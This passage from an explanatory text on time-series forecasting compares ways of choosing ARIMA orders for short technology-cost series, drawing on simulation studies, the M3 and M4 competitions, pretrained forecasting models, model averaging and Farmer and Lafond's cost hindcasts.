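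For technology series, the problem is probably less serious than the reported rates suggest. Wheeler and Ionides report that models with only autoregressive or only moving-average terms rarely need more than one start. AICc also seldom chooses large mixed models on 15 or 20 observations. ARIMA(1,1,1) is the main exception, because it is small enough to be a realistic candidate and its autoregressive and moving-average terms can cancel.

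Wheeler and Ionides fitted the same 16 models to the level of Lake Michigan-Huron at the start of each year from 1860 to 2014. With the standard routine, ARMA(2,1) had the lowest AIC, at −38.4, followed by AR(1) at −38.0. But some of the AICs were inconsistent with each other. Adding one term can raise the AIC by at most 2, yet it rose by 3.9, from −36.9 for ARMA(2,2) to −33.0 for ARMA(3,2). Searching from many starting points lowered the AIC of ARMA(3,2) to −36.4. ARMA(2,1) still had the lowest AIC, and its coefficients did not change.

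The lake series probably doesn't need an ARMA(2,1) model. Its fitted autoregressive coefficients are −0.053 and 0.791, and its moving-average coefficient is 1.000. The autoregressive polynomial is about (1 − 0.863z)(1 + 0.916z), and the moving-average polynomial is (1 + z). The factors (1 + 0.916z) and (1 + z) nearly cancel, leaving approximately an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.86.

A confidence interval for the moving-average coefficient calculated from the shape of the likelihood includes zero, even though R gives the coefficient a standard error of only 0.024, which suggests very strong evidence for the term. Wheeler and Ionides also simulated series from the fitted AR(1) and found that an ARMA(2,1) fitted to them often had a moving-average coefficient near 1. They could not rule out the AR(1). Here auto.arima's rule against roots close to 1 would help by rejecting the ARMA(2,1), leaving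 the AR(1) with the lowest AIC.

### AIC, AICc and BIC on short series

*Performances of Various Order Selection Criteria for Autoregressive Process* (Liew, 2021) compares the criteria on series of 30 to 960 observations. For each true order and length, Liew simulated 1,000 autoregressions and used each criterion to choose an order from 1 to 20. The table shows the percentage of series for which each criterion gave the true order. The BIC columns show what Liew calls SIC.

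| Observations | Order 2: AIC | AICc | BIC | Order 6: AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.2 | 49.8 | 52.5 | 45.5 |
| 60 | 63.2 | 63.3 | 62.6 | 49.5 | 51.8 | 46.5 |
| 120 | 69.6 | 69.6 | 68.3 | 54.7 | 55.3 | 52.7 |
| 960 | 80.1 | 80.1 | 84.2 | 72.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |

On short series, BIC and AICc select the right order about equally often, but their errors differ. With 30 observations and a true order of 2, BIC selected too low an order in 36 per cent of series and too high an order in under 2 per cent, compared with 28 per cent and 10 per cent for AICc.

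These rates are only a rough guide. The coefficients ranged from −1 to 1, so many were large and easy to detect. Liew required the coefficients to sum to between −1 and 1 to keep the series stationary, but this is not sufficient. An AR(2) with coefficients −0.9 and 0.5 meets the condition but oscillates with ever larger swings. It is also odd that AIC and AICc have identical rates for order 2 at 30 observations, even though their penalties for the higher candidate orders differ greatly at that length. The AIC formula in the article has the wrong sign in front of its measure of fit, although this may be only a misprint.

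Many technology series are shorter still. For these, we can estimate recovery rates in the simplest case, where the program chooses between only two models, the random walk with drift and ARIMA(1,1,0) with drift. Suppose the yearly changes follow an AR(1) with φ = 0.5. With n changes, the estimate of φ is roughly normal, with a mean of 0.5 − 2.5/n and a variance of 0.75/n. The mean is below 0.5 because estimating the drift and φ from the same few years biases φ downwards. The program includes the term when the estimate is above the threshold for its criterion, such as 0.46 for AICc with 15 years of data. This gives the following chances of choosing the right model:

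| Years of data | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 43% | 28% | 34% |
| 20 | 60% | 49% | 48% |
| 30 | 83% | 78% | 70% |
| 40 | 94% | 92% | 84% |

With 15 years of data, all three criteria miss the term more often than they find it, even though a coefficient of 0.5 is fairly large. AIC finds it most often, but when the costs really follow a random walk with drift, AIC also adds the unnecessary term in about 19 per cent of 15-year series, compared with 13 per cent for BIC and 10 per cent for AICc. A full search considers dozens of models, so it is less likely to find exactly the right one than this two-way choice.

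Small coefficients are hard to detect in longer series too. *Estimating the ARMA orders*, a lesson in an online course text, simulates 100 series of 100 observations from an AR(2) with coefficients 0.8 and 0.1. With d and q fixed at zero, auto.arima chose the correct order for 22 of them, AR(1) for 71 and AR(3) for 7. Leaving out the coefficient of 0.1 adds about 1 per cent to the mean squared error one step ahead, and so does estimating it from 100 observations, so AR(1) should forecast about as well as the correct model.

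### Other ways to choose the order

Some methods look for patterns in the autocorrelations instead of comparing likelihoods. SAS offers two, ESACF (the extended sample autocorrelation function) and SCAN (the smallest canonical correlation method). For each candidate p, ESACF removes an estimate of the autoregressive part and calculates the autocorrelations of the remainder. If p is right, the remainder is a moving average, whose autocorrelations are zero after lag q. The results go in a table with p down the side and q across the top. The insignificant values should form a triangle with its corner at the right order. SCAN looks for a rectangle of insignificant values in a similar table, using correlations between groups of neighbouring observations.

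In simulations of integrated processes, which need differencing, SCAN identified the correct order at best 79 per cent of the time and ESACF at best 80 per cent. Both methods did poorly on some processes, and human experts were inconsistent too. Identification is difficult partly because different orders can describe almost the same process. For instance, an ARIMA(2,1,0) with coefficients 0.8 and −0.2 is very close to an ARIMA(1,1,0). Including the second coefficient improves forecasts one year ahead only if there are more than about 24 yearly changes to estimate it from.

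Pattern methods are a poor choice for short series. *A comparison of some autocovariance-based methods of arma model selection* found that they often choose too low an order with 30 to 100 observations, and that information criteria seem to do better. In a more recent simulation, Royer-Carenzi and Hassani (2025) found that autocorrelation methods work on sufficiently long series but tend to drop the last moving-average term when its coefficient is close to zero (*Deviations from Normality in Autocorrelation Functions and Their Implications for MA(q) Modeling*).

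The same article explains that the sample autocorrelations of any series sum to exactly −½ over all lags, so they cannot behave like independent normal draws around zero, which is the assumption behind the chance bands on autocorrelation plots. Royer-Carenzi and Hassani recommend wider bands at later lags to allow for the autocorrelations found at earlier ones. With 15 observations and a first autocorrelation of 0.5, the band at lag 2 widens from ±0.51 to ±0.62. This avoids some false detections but makes a real second term even harder to detect.

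Tang and Röllin (2018), in *Model Identification for ARMA Time Series Through Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained neural networks to recognize the order directly from the data. They generated as many artificial series as the training needed, each with 1,000 observations, and p and q ranged from 0 to 9. They then compared the networks with full searches by auto.arima on 10,000 new series:

| Method | p right | q right | Both right | Computing time |
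|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 23.8% | 26.7% | 11.7% | 165 hours |
| BIC | 35.2% | 35.6% | 21.0% | 79 hours |
| Neural networks | 41.0% | 40.0% | 20.5% | under 1 hour |

Random guessing would get both orders right 1 per cent of the time. The networks find both orders about as often as BIC and are much faster, but their accuracy depends on the training data. Networks trained on series with frequent extreme shocks found both orders in only 3.6 per cent of series with normal shocks. Tang and Röllin also describe an earlier network by Chenoweth and colleagues, which chose among eight models with orders up to 2. It chose the right model for 49 per cent of series with 3,000 observations but only 20 per cent of those with 100. Guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

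Another aim is stability, meaning that similar series should lead to similar orders. Fenga's method fits a long autoregression to the data and uses it to generate many artificial series. It then applies the criterion to each one and uses the order selected most often. With 15 years of data, the long autoregression is a rough estimate, so the artificial series may not closely resemble the real process.

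McLatchie, Alonzo Matamoros and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian order identification of ARMA models with projection predictive inference*, start from a large model that forecasts well and look for the smallest model that gives nearly the same forecasts. They tested the method on 100 simulated series of 500 observations from each of several processes. The orders auto.arima chose varied widely from one series to the next, while those the new method chose varied much less, especially p. On real data, the new method's models predicted at least as well as auto.arima's. Because the method doesn't assume that a true model exists, it is a more natural approach for real series than one designed to recover an order.

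### Why a wrong order can still forecast well

In simulations that score both orders and forecasts, finding the right order is only loosely connected to forecasting well. Arlt, Trcka and Arltová (2017), in *The Problem of the SARIMA Model Selection for the Forecasting Purpose*, simulated 100 series of 150 observations from each of 14,641 seasonal processes. They used the first 126 observations of each series to choose a model and the last 24 to score its forecasts. They used two programs, one that chose the model with the lowest AIC and another that combined AIC with tests on the coefficients and residuals.

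The AIC program found a correct model 66.7 per cent of the time and the other program 50.6 per cent. These rates are high partly because no order could exceed 1. The programs differed much less in forecast accuracy. Their average forecast errors were within 1 per cent of each other for 58.3 per cent of the processes. The AIC program forecast better for 36.7 per cent and the other program for 5 per cent.

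Models with different orders can give nearly identical forecasts. In an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.5, a shock of 1 has effects of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. An MA(2) with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.25 has the same first two effects and then stops. Using it to forecast the AR(1) series one step ahead raises the mean squared error by only 1.6 per cent and the typical error by 0.8 per cent. Even an MA(1) with a coefficient of 0.5 raises the typical error by only about 3 per cent. In the test of auto.arima, the program chose an MA(1) or an MA(2) for 378 of the 5,000 AR(1) series. All of these counted as failures, although many would have made forecasts only slightly less accurate.

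Estimation error is another reason. Like Diebold and Kilian, Arlt and colleagues found that an unnecessary difference can improve forecasts of a stationary series. Their result held when the autoregressive coefficient was between 0.90 and 0.95. They suggest that the correct model's estimated coefficients vary too much from series to series.

Choosing the wrong order affects prediction intervals more than point forecasts. Suppose again that yearly changes in log cost follow an AR(1) with φ = 0.5, and that AICc chooses the random walk with drift, as it usually would with 15 years of data. The point forecast ten years ahead will be close to the correct model's, because the same drift dominates both. But one bad year tends to follow another, so shocks accumulate faster than the random walk allows. The variance of the ten-year error is about 2.6 times what the random walk implies, even before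 allowing for errors in the drift. The random walk's prediction interval is therefore only about 60 per cent as wide as it should be.

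## Forecast accuracy across large collections of series

Forecasting competitions show how well automatic selection works on real data. The organisers collect many series, hold back the last few observations of each, and score every method's forecasts against those observations. The best known are the M-competitions, started by Spyros Makridakis. The first used 1,001 series, the M3 competition of 2000 used 3,003, and the M4 competition of 2018 used 100,000.

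The first competition reported MAPE. The M3 and M4 used a symmetric version, sMAPE, which divides each error by the average of the actual value and the forecast:

sMAPE = mean of 200 × |actual − forecast| / (actual + forecast)

sMAPE penalises a forecast that is too high less than one that is too low by the same amount. If the actual cost is 100 dollars, a forecast of 110 scores 9.5 and a forecast of 90 scores 10.5, so sMAPE slightly favours methods that underestimate how fast a cost will fall. The M4 also used the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). For yearly data, this is the mean absolute error divided by the average absolute yearly change in the data the forecaster had. A MASE of 3 means that the average forecast error was three times the average yearly change.

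### The Box–Jenkins step that hurt accuracy

In the first competition, single exponential smoothing forecast better than Box–Jenkins models at most horizons. This was puzzling because single exponential smoothing is a special case of ARIMA. In *ARMA Models and the Box–Jenkins Methodology*, Makridakis and Hibon (1997) looked for the cause by running an automatic Box–Jenkins program on all 1,001 series and changing one step at a time.

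Most steps made little difference. Removing the seasonal pattern before fitting and taking logarithms or a similar transformation each improved accuracy slightly. The gain from transformations grew with the horizon but was statistically significant only at 18 periods ahead. Fitting a straight trend line instead of differencing was slightly worse for short horizons and slightly better for long ones.

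How the trend was handled mattered most. Makridakis and Hibon tried four ways of damping it, which means making each further step of the trend smaller than the last, and all four forecast consistently better than differencing. Suppose log cost has been falling by 0.10 a year and damping multiplies each year's step by a further 0.9. Log cost then falls by 0.59 over ten years instead of 1.00, so the cost ends at 56 per cent of its present level instead of 37 per cent. With damped trends, the ARMA models did slightly better than the simple methods that had outperformed them.

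Always using an AR(1), an AR(2) or an ARMA(1,1) on the seasonally adjusted data gave forecasts at least as accurate as those from the values of p and q the program chose. Pure moving-average models were worse at short horizons.

### Experts, programs and criteria

Makridakis and Hibon found that experts who chose orders by reading plots forecast about as accurately as an automatic program on the same 111 series from the first M-competition. The experts modelled only 111 of the competition's 1,001 series because each one took them about an hour.

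*A Comparison of Box–Jenkins and objective methods for determining the order* (Beveridge and Oickle, 1994) used textbook series and found that many automatic criteria chose models that forecast as well as the textbook authors' models or better. Textbook series should favour the experts more than other series do, since textbook authors choose examples that illustrate the method well. The best automatic choices were similar in size to the textbook models but often had different orders. Whether a model was too large or too small depended on the forecast horizon.

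On short series, the choice between criteria makes little difference because they usually select the same model. In the earlier comparison of a random walk with drift and ARIMA(1,1,0) with drift, with 20 years of data and a true φ of 0.5, AIC and BIC disagree in 12 per cent of series. In those series, including the extra term reduces the one-year-ahead mean squared error by about 0.3σ². Averaged over all series, AIC's advantage is a little under 2 per cent of the typical error. If the yearly changes are independent, BIC is better by less than half a per cent. AICc and BIC hardly differ at this length. The gap between AIC and the other two can be larger in a full search.

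### Yearly series in the M3 and M4 competitions

The M3 competition included 645 yearly series and the M4 included 23,000, and both required forecasts one to six years ahead. The Theta method, which won the M3, fits a straight trend line but projects only half its slope, starting from a level estimated by simple exponential smoothing.

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, wanted to know why this works, and built a simpler version called THIMA:

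1. Take logarithms, unless a test on the variances favours the original scale.
2. Calculate the average yearly change and subtract half of it from every change.
3. Fit an MA(1) to the result.
4. Forecast with half the average change per year, plus the MA(1) correction, which shifts the whole forecast up or down.

This is in effect an ARIMA(0,1,1) with half the usual drift, and nobody has to choose an order. For the six invented costs used earlier, half the drift gives a ten-year-ahead forecast of about 37 dollars before the MA(1) correction, compared with 22 dollars for the full drift.

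The table gives average scores on the yearly series. The first four rows are the competitions' published results, and the last comes from Castle and colleagues.

| Method | M3 sMAPE | M4 sMAPE | M4 MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk without drift | 17.88 | 16.34 | 3.97 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | – | 15.36 | 3.44 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 17.73 | 15.17 | 3.40 |
| Theta | 16.97 | 14.59 | 3.38 |
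| THIMA with logs | 16.10 | 13.55 | 3.05 |

In the M3 competition, the program Forecast Pro, restricted to ARIMA models, was only about 1 per cent better than a flat line through the last observation. In the M4, auto.arima was 7 per cent better than the flat line. Automatic ARIMA's sMAPE was about 4 per cent higher than Theta's in both competitions. THIMA's sMAPE in the M4 was 11 per cent lower than auto.arima's.

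That 11 per cent overstates the case for fixed orders. Castle and colleagues designed THIMA after the M4 had ended, when they could see which methods had done well. Part of the gain also comes from taking logarithms, which auto.arima does not do by default. In their M3 calculations, taking logs alone improved the Theta method's sMAPE from 16.72 to 16.00. The rankings are also sensitive to small changes in the data. On the M3 data, Theta with logs was slightly better than THIMA with logs, but dropping the last observation of each series reversed the order.

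The results show that a simple model with a damped trend can beat automatic ARIMA on yearly data. However, neither competition's benchmarks included a random walk with full drift, or ARIMA(0,1,0) with drift, so its performance can't be judged from these results. That model is the obvious simple alternative for forecasting a falling technology cost.

Hyndman suggested, based on the M3 results, that having so many ARIMA models to choose from harms forecasts. On the seasonal series, exponential smoothing forecast better than ARIMA, although it offered far fewer models. Hyndman and Khandakar report that ARIMA did better on the annual series. This fits his suggestion, because annual series need no seasonal terms and so leave far fewer candidate models. But seasonal and annual series also differ in other ways, and a direct test would vary the number of candidates on the same series.

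### What selection costs at 24 observations

In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) measured how much forecast error increases when the orders must be chosen from the data. They simulated series from nine known processes, with 200 series for each process and length, and forecast 12 steps ahead. For three non-seasonal ARIMA processes, they compared statsforecast's AutoARIMA with a model that was given the true orders and estimated only the coefficients. With 24 observations, AutoARIMA's average error was 9.9 to 13.9 per cent higher than that model's.

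One of these processes, an ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift, resembles a technology cost in that its shocks accumulate around a trend. The table gives the average MASE for this process.

| Observations | Random walk without drift | Exponential smoothing | AutoARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4.41 | 4.89 | 5.28 |
| 48 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 4.68 |
| 96 | 4.13 | 3.94 | 3.94 |
| 200 | 4.51 | 4.28 | 4.20 |

AutoARIMA's candidates included the true model, but with 24 observations its error was 20 per cent higher than that of a flat forecast. Choosing the orders explains only part of this. Even with the true orders, the error must have been at least 4.63, so estimating the coefficients and the drift also added to the error. AutoARIMA was more accurate than the flat forecast only in the series of 96 and 200 observations.

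The flat forecast did so well because the drift was weak, about a ninth of the standard deviation of the changes. The drift in technology costs is often much stronger. Another of the nine processes was a noisy logistic curve, the usual S-shape of technology adoption. With 24 observations of this process, AutoARIMA had a MASE of 1.08 and the flat forecast had one of 5.42.

### Pretrained forecasting models

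A pretrained forecasting model is a neural network that has been trained on a very large number of series and can forecast a new one without being fitted to it. Using such a model doesn't require choosing orders. Developers usually compare these models with automatic ARIMA.

Ebrahim and colleagues compared TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, with AutoARIMA across 36 combinations of process and length. TimesFM-3 was significantly more accurate in 11 combinations and significantly less accurate in 9. There was no significant difference in the other 16.

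The length of the history made a large difference on real data. Ebrahim and colleagues took 1,000 monthly series from the M4 and forecast the official 18-month test period from shortened histories. The table gives the average MASE. TiRex is another pretrained model, and the combination is the simple average of the Theta, exponential smoothing and AutoARIMA forecasts.

| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 months | Full history |
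|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.916 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.929 |
| Combination | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.929 |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.129 | 0.996 | 0.966 |
| Theta | 1.150 | 1.011 | 1.006 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.939 |

With 24 months of data, AutoARIMA had the highest error in the table, 14 per cent above TiRex. With the full history (a median of 281 months), its error was within 3 per cent of TiRex's, and it was more accurate than exponential smoothing and Theta. The 24-month results probably exaggerate how poorly AutoARIMA does on annual data. Two years of monthly data contain only two seasonal cycles, too few for the program to fit a seasonal model, but annual series have no seasonal pattern and so avoid this problem.

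The pretrained models may also have seen some M4 data during training. To rule this out, Ebrahim and colleagues forecast 101 monthly American macroeconomic series from January 2025 to June 2026, a period after the documented end of the TimesFM models' training data. AutoARIMA had the lowest average MASE, 0.540, followed by TiRex and the combination at 0.556, with TimesFM-3 at 0.607. The differences between these methods were not statistically significant. Part of TimesFM-3's higher average comes from a few series on which it extended a recent movement much too far.

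Oreshkin, Jauhari and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone*, trained neural networks entirely on about a billion artificial series generated from seasonal ARIMA models with added noise. These networks forecast better than AutoARIMA on GIFT-Eval, a varied benchmark with many noisy series. Results were mixed on the shorter and smoother series of the M-competitions and a tourism collection, where AutoARIMA remained very strong.

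Current leaderboards provide little evidence on yearly series. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) has 100 forecasting tasks, but only four of its datasets are yearly. Shchur and colleagues count one yearly dataset in GIFT-Eval and none in a third benchmark, TIME. The technical report *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) ranks five pretrained models above the other 24 methods on fev-bench: TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0. Their lead comes almost entirely from more frequent data because so few of the datasets are yearly.

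### Averaging models instead of choosing one

A forecaster who does not trust a single choice can keep several models and average their forecasts. AIC weights are one way to do this. If Δᵢ is the AIC of model i minus the lowest AIC among the candidates, the weight of model i is

wᵢ = exp(−Δᵢ/2) / Σⱼ exp(−Δⱼ/2)

A model with an AIC 2 points above the lowest gets 37 per cent of the best model's weight, and a model 10 points above gets less than 1 per cent. AICc or BIC can replace AIC in the formula. If the models have equal prior probabilities, the BIC weights approximate their posterior probabilities. As with selection, the weights make sense only for models with the same d.

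Suppose that a technology costs 100 dollars after 15 years of data. Log cost has fallen by an average of 0.10 a year, the yearly changes have a standard deviation of 0.20, and the latest change was −0.20. The estimated AR(1) coefficient is 0.4. These figures give the following AICc values and weights:

| Model | AICc | Weight | Cost after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk with drift | −0.24 | 0.40 | $36.80 |
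| Random walk without drift | 0.12 | 0.34 | $100.00 |
| ARIMA(1,1,0) with drift | 0.63 | 0.26 | $34.40 |

The model with the lowest AICc gives a forecast of 36.80 dollars. Averaging the models' log forecasts gives 50.60 dollars with AICc weights and 50.20 dollars with equal weights. In a series this short, the AICc values of small models are often so close that their AICc weights are nearly equal.

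Averaging also makes the forecast more stable. If the standard deviation were 0.22 instead of 0.20, AICc would select the random walk without drift and the forecast would jump from 36.80 to 100 dollars, while the weighted average would rise only from 50.60 to 53.60 dollars. The forecaster still has to decide which models are sensible candidates. One who is confident that the decline will continue should leave out the model without drift. The weighted average of the other two is then 35.80 dollars, almost the same as the selected model's 36.80.

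Competition results favour averaging forecasts with equal weights over selecting one method. Across all 3,003 M3 series, R's automatic ARIMA has an sMAPE of 13.57 and its automatic exponential smoothing 13.07, while the average of their forecasts has 12.77. The absolute error of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute errors, and it is smaller whenever one forecast is too high and the other too low.

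This guarantee covers only the comparison with a typical member, so one bad method can still make the average worse than the best member. On the simulated logistic curves with 24 observations, Theta's MASE was 3.18. Including Theta raised the combination's error to 1.68, compared with 1.08 for AutoARIMA alone. Castle and colleagues therefore recommend averaging only methods that are not "poisonous". For a steadily falling cost, the random walk without drift may be poisonous.

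### Choosing a model by its hindcasts

Rolling hindcasts seem the most direct way to choose a model because they measure forecast errors instead of fit. Unlike AIC, they can also compare models with different d. However, a short series yields few forecast errors. The table shows how many forecasts a series of 20 annual observations allows. The last column counts forecasts that cover non-overlapping periods when the first forecast uses ten years of data.

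| Horizon | First forecast after 6 years | First forecast after 10 years | Without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 years | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 years | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 years | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Starting the forecasts earlier in a series gives more of them, but the first ones come from models fitted to very few years. For fev-bench, Shchur and colleagues set the minimum history before the first forecast at twice the horizon plus one. For a five-year horizon, this is 11 years, which leaves five overlapping forecasts from 20 annual observations.

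Ten one-year errors are too few to separate similar models. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the standard error of the mean absolute error is about 24 per cent of that mean. Comparing two models on the same years is more precise because both have large errors in the same unusual years. But even if their errors have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of the difference is still about 12 per cent of the mean absolute error. Automatic ARIMA and Theta differed by only 4 per cent on the yearly M4 series, and measuring that difference took thousands of series.

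Hindcasts of a single series can reveal a model that fails badly, such as one with an unnecessary second difference, but they are not a reliable way to choose between ARIMA(0,1,0) and ARIMA(1,1,0). Pooling forecast errors across many technologies provides much more evidence.

### How often prediction intervals contain the outcome

The usual formula for an ARIMA prediction interval allows only for future shocks. It assumes that the program has chosen the right orders and that the estimated coefficients are exact, so the interval is usually too narrow.

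The earlier electricity series shows how much the width of a forecast interval can depend on the model. The ARIMA(2,1,2) model that auto.arima selected gives a 95 per cent interval of 4,172 to 4,887 billion kilowatt-hours for 2013, ten years ahead. The automatically selected exponential smoothing model gives an interval of 3,012 to 5,730, nearly four times as wide. Both models fit the past about equally well, with average percentage errors of 2.1 and 1.9.

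In the 15-year example above, we can estimate how much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of model. Averaging the three models gives a forecast variance of

Σᵢ wᵢ[vᵢ + (fᵢ − f̄)²]

where fᵢ is the log forecast of model i, vᵢ its variance and f̄ the weighted average forecast. The first part averages the variances within the models, and the second measures how far their forecasts disagree. Ten years ahead, the first part is 0.55 and the second is 0.24, for a total of 0.78. The random walk with drift on its own has a variance of 0.40, so its interval is only about 72 per cent as wide as one that allows for all three models. Neither figure includes errors in the estimated drift, which would widen both intervals further.

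Prediction intervals can contain fewer outcomes than their nominal level, on both real and simulated data. In 2002, Hyndman and three co-authors tested automatic exponential smoothing on competition data and found that its 95 per cent intervals contained between 71 and 87 per cent of outcomes. Ebrahim and colleagues tested AutoARIMA's 80 per cent intervals on nine simulated processes. The intervals contained 79.4 per cent of outcomes on average, but 98.6 per cent for series with a sudden jump and 70.6 per cent for the ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift. If the forecast errors are normal, a 95 per cent interval that is too narrow by the same proportion as in the ARIMA(1,1,1) case would contain about 89 per cent of outcomes.

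These figures average over series of 24 to 200 observations. Across the nine processes, AutoARIMA's intervals were too narrow with 24 observations and about right or slightly too wide with 96 or more. Coverage also fell at longer horizons. In a second simulation, AutoARIMA's 80 per cent intervals contained 76 per cent of outcomes over the first 12 steps and 72 per cent over steps 25 to 48.

To correct forecast intervals that were too narrow, Castle and colleagues held back data from the M4 series, measured how much wider the intervals needed to be at each horizon, and added an amount that shrinks as the series gets longer. For their own method on the yearly series, the coverage of the 95 per cent intervals was then within 0.2 percentage points of the target. The correction needs a large collection of similar series, because 15 years of data on one technology are too few to estimate how often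 its intervals miss the actual value.

### How far these series resemble technology series

The competition series are similar in length to technology series. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) gives the range of lengths for each collection. Without the six years held back for testing, the yearly M3 series have 14 to 41 observations. The yearly M4 series start at 13, though a few have hundreds. The subjects match less well, because neither collection has a technology category. The M3 covers business, demography, finance and economics, and the M4 has similar categories. The M4's organisers also removed the names of the series, so nobody can pick out the technology series and score them separately.

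Castle and colleagues found that most yearly M4 series behave like random walks with drift on a log scale, with an occasional large shock. Farmer and Lafond use nearly the same model for technology costs, but the trends in the M4 are weaker than those in technology costs. To imitate the yearly data, Castle and colleagues simulated series with average growth of about 3 per cent a year and yearly shocks of about 6 per cent. By comparison, the cost of solar modules fell by an average of 12.7 per cent a year between 1956 and 2013.

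Strong trends weaken the case for halving the drift. If log cost follows a random walk with true drift μ and the forecaster estimates the drift from n changes, halving the estimate reduces its random error but introduces a bias of μ/2. It improves the forecast on average only if

|μ| < 1.73σ/√n

With 15 years of data and yearly shocks of 0.10, the limit is a drift of 0.046. A cost that falls by 10 per cent a year has a drift well above that in size, so the full drift gives better forecasts as long as the old rate of decline continues. With shocks of 0.20, the limit rises to 0.093, which is close to the cost's drift, and the two forecasts are about equally good.

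Damping also helps when trends fade, which this calculation ignores. Adoption shares must slow down as they approach 100 per cent, so the competition results may apply to them better than to costs. How well the results apply to patent counts depends on whether the field is still growing or has matured. The warning about complicated ARIMA models applies more readily to technology series, because it depends on the number of observations, and these series have no more observations than the yearly series in the M3 and M4.

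## Hindcasts of technology costs with one order for all

The best evidence on technology costs comes from far fewer series than the M3 and M4 competitions used. Farmer and Lafond gathered 66 series of unit costs, most of them from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, and hindcast them all. They considered the series too short to show how many differences each one needs or to tell one ARMA model from another, so they gave every technology the same order and let only the drift and the volatility (the standard deviation of the yearly changes in log cost) vary between technologies.

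### The cost series

Farmer and Lafond were interested in technologies that were improving, so they dropped 13 series in which the average decline in cost was not significant at the 10 per cent level. These included crude oil, motor gasoline and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. The remaining 53 series are 8 to 79 years long, with a median of 15. Chemicals and metals account for 39 of them. The table shows a few of the others and two extremes from the chemical sector, with the moving-average coefficient θ estimated separately for each series.

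| Technology | Years | Drift | Volatility | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | 79 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Solar modules | 34 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| DRAM memory chips | 37 | −0.45 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −0.84 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 20 | −0.04 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Ammonia | 13 | −0.07 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Phenol | 14 | −0.08 | 0.09 | −1.00 |

The selection used the full series, including the years the hindcasts then forecast. A forecaster at the time would not have known which technologies would keep improving, so the hindcasts may make forecasting look somewhat easier than it was.

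Technologies that improve faster also have larger yearly shocks. A straight line fitted across the 53 technologies gives a volatility of 0.02 plus 0.76 times the average yearly fall in log cost. A technology with a drift of −0.10 therefore has a typical volatility of about 0.10. Part of this pattern comes from how the technologies were selected, because the significance test would have excluded a series with a weak trend and large shocks.

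The Theta method halves the drift. By the rule in the previous section, if the drift is constant, a technology on this line with 15 years of data gets better forecasts from the full drift when its cost falls by more than about 1.5 per cent a year.

### Rolling forecasts from six years of data

The hindcasts for each technology start with the first six years, which give five yearly changes in log cost. The average of these changes is the estimated drift, and the forecast adds it to the latest log cost once for each year ahead, up to 20 years. The six-year window then moves forward one year and the procedure repeats. A 15-year series gives 45 forecasts, and all 53 series give 6,391.

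Farmer and Lafond chose such a short window to get as many forecasts as possible. Even so, the six longest series supply 55 per cent of the forecasts, and milk alone supplies 1,270. Only nine series are long enough for a forecast 20 years ahead, and milk accounts for 54 of the 121 forecasts at that horizon. Farmer and Lafond report that neither weighting the technologies equally nor removing half of them at random changes the results qualitatively.

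The forecasts overlap, so their errors are correlated and standard significance tests do not apply. Farmer and Lafond instead simulated the whole collection many times. Each time, they used the model under test to generate an artificial series for each technology, with the same length, drift and volatility as the real one, and ran the same hindcasts on it. The results show how large the errors should be if the model is right, and how much they should vary by chance. The procedure simulates each technology separately, so if a rise in oil prices affects many chemicals in the same year, the real errors will vary more than the simulated ones.

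### How large the errors should be

Suppose that log cost follows a random walk with drift μ and volatility K. A forecaster estimates the drift as μ̂ from m yearly changes and forecasts h years ahead. The forecast error is

h(μ − μ̂) + ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_h

These are the two sources of error from the section on differencing, and together they have variance K²(h + h²/m).

Errors for DRAM are naturally much larger than errors for milk. To pool them, Farmer and Lafond divide each error by K̂, the volatility estimated from the same m changes. With normally distributed shocks, K̂ is independent of the forecast error, and the average of K²/K̂² is (m − 1)/(m − 3). The expected squared normalised error is therefore

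E[(error/K̂)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

The right-hand side contains neither the drift nor the volatility, so it is the same for every technology. Dividing the normalised error by the square root of h + h²/m also removes the effect of the horizon. The result follows a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, so all 6,391 errors can be compared with one curve.

For 15 yearly changes, a horizon of five years and an estimated volatility of 0.10, the formula gives 14/12 × (5 + 25/15) = 7.78, whose square root is 2.79. Multiplying this by the volatility gives a typical (root mean square) error in log cost of 0.28. An error of that size puts the actual cost 32 per cent above the forecast or 24 per cent below it.

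### Adding one shared moving-average coefficient

The mean square of the real errors was about twice the value this formula predicts, far outside the range of the replicas. Farmer and Lafond therefore assumed that costs follow an ARIMA(0,1,1) with drift and a positive θ that is the same for every technology. They kept the random walk's point forecasts and changed only the expected size of the errors.

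With a positive θ, a shock of 1 raises log cost by 1 in its own year and by a further θ in the next. The table shows how the shocks add up for m = 15, h = 5 and θ = 0.63, the value Farmer and Lafond adopted. The contributions are in units of σ², the variance of one shock.

| Shocks | Number | Effect of each on the error | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the first change | 1 | −hθ/m = −0.21 | 0.04 |
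| Later observed years except the latest | 14 | −h(1 + θ)/m = −0.54 | 4.13 |
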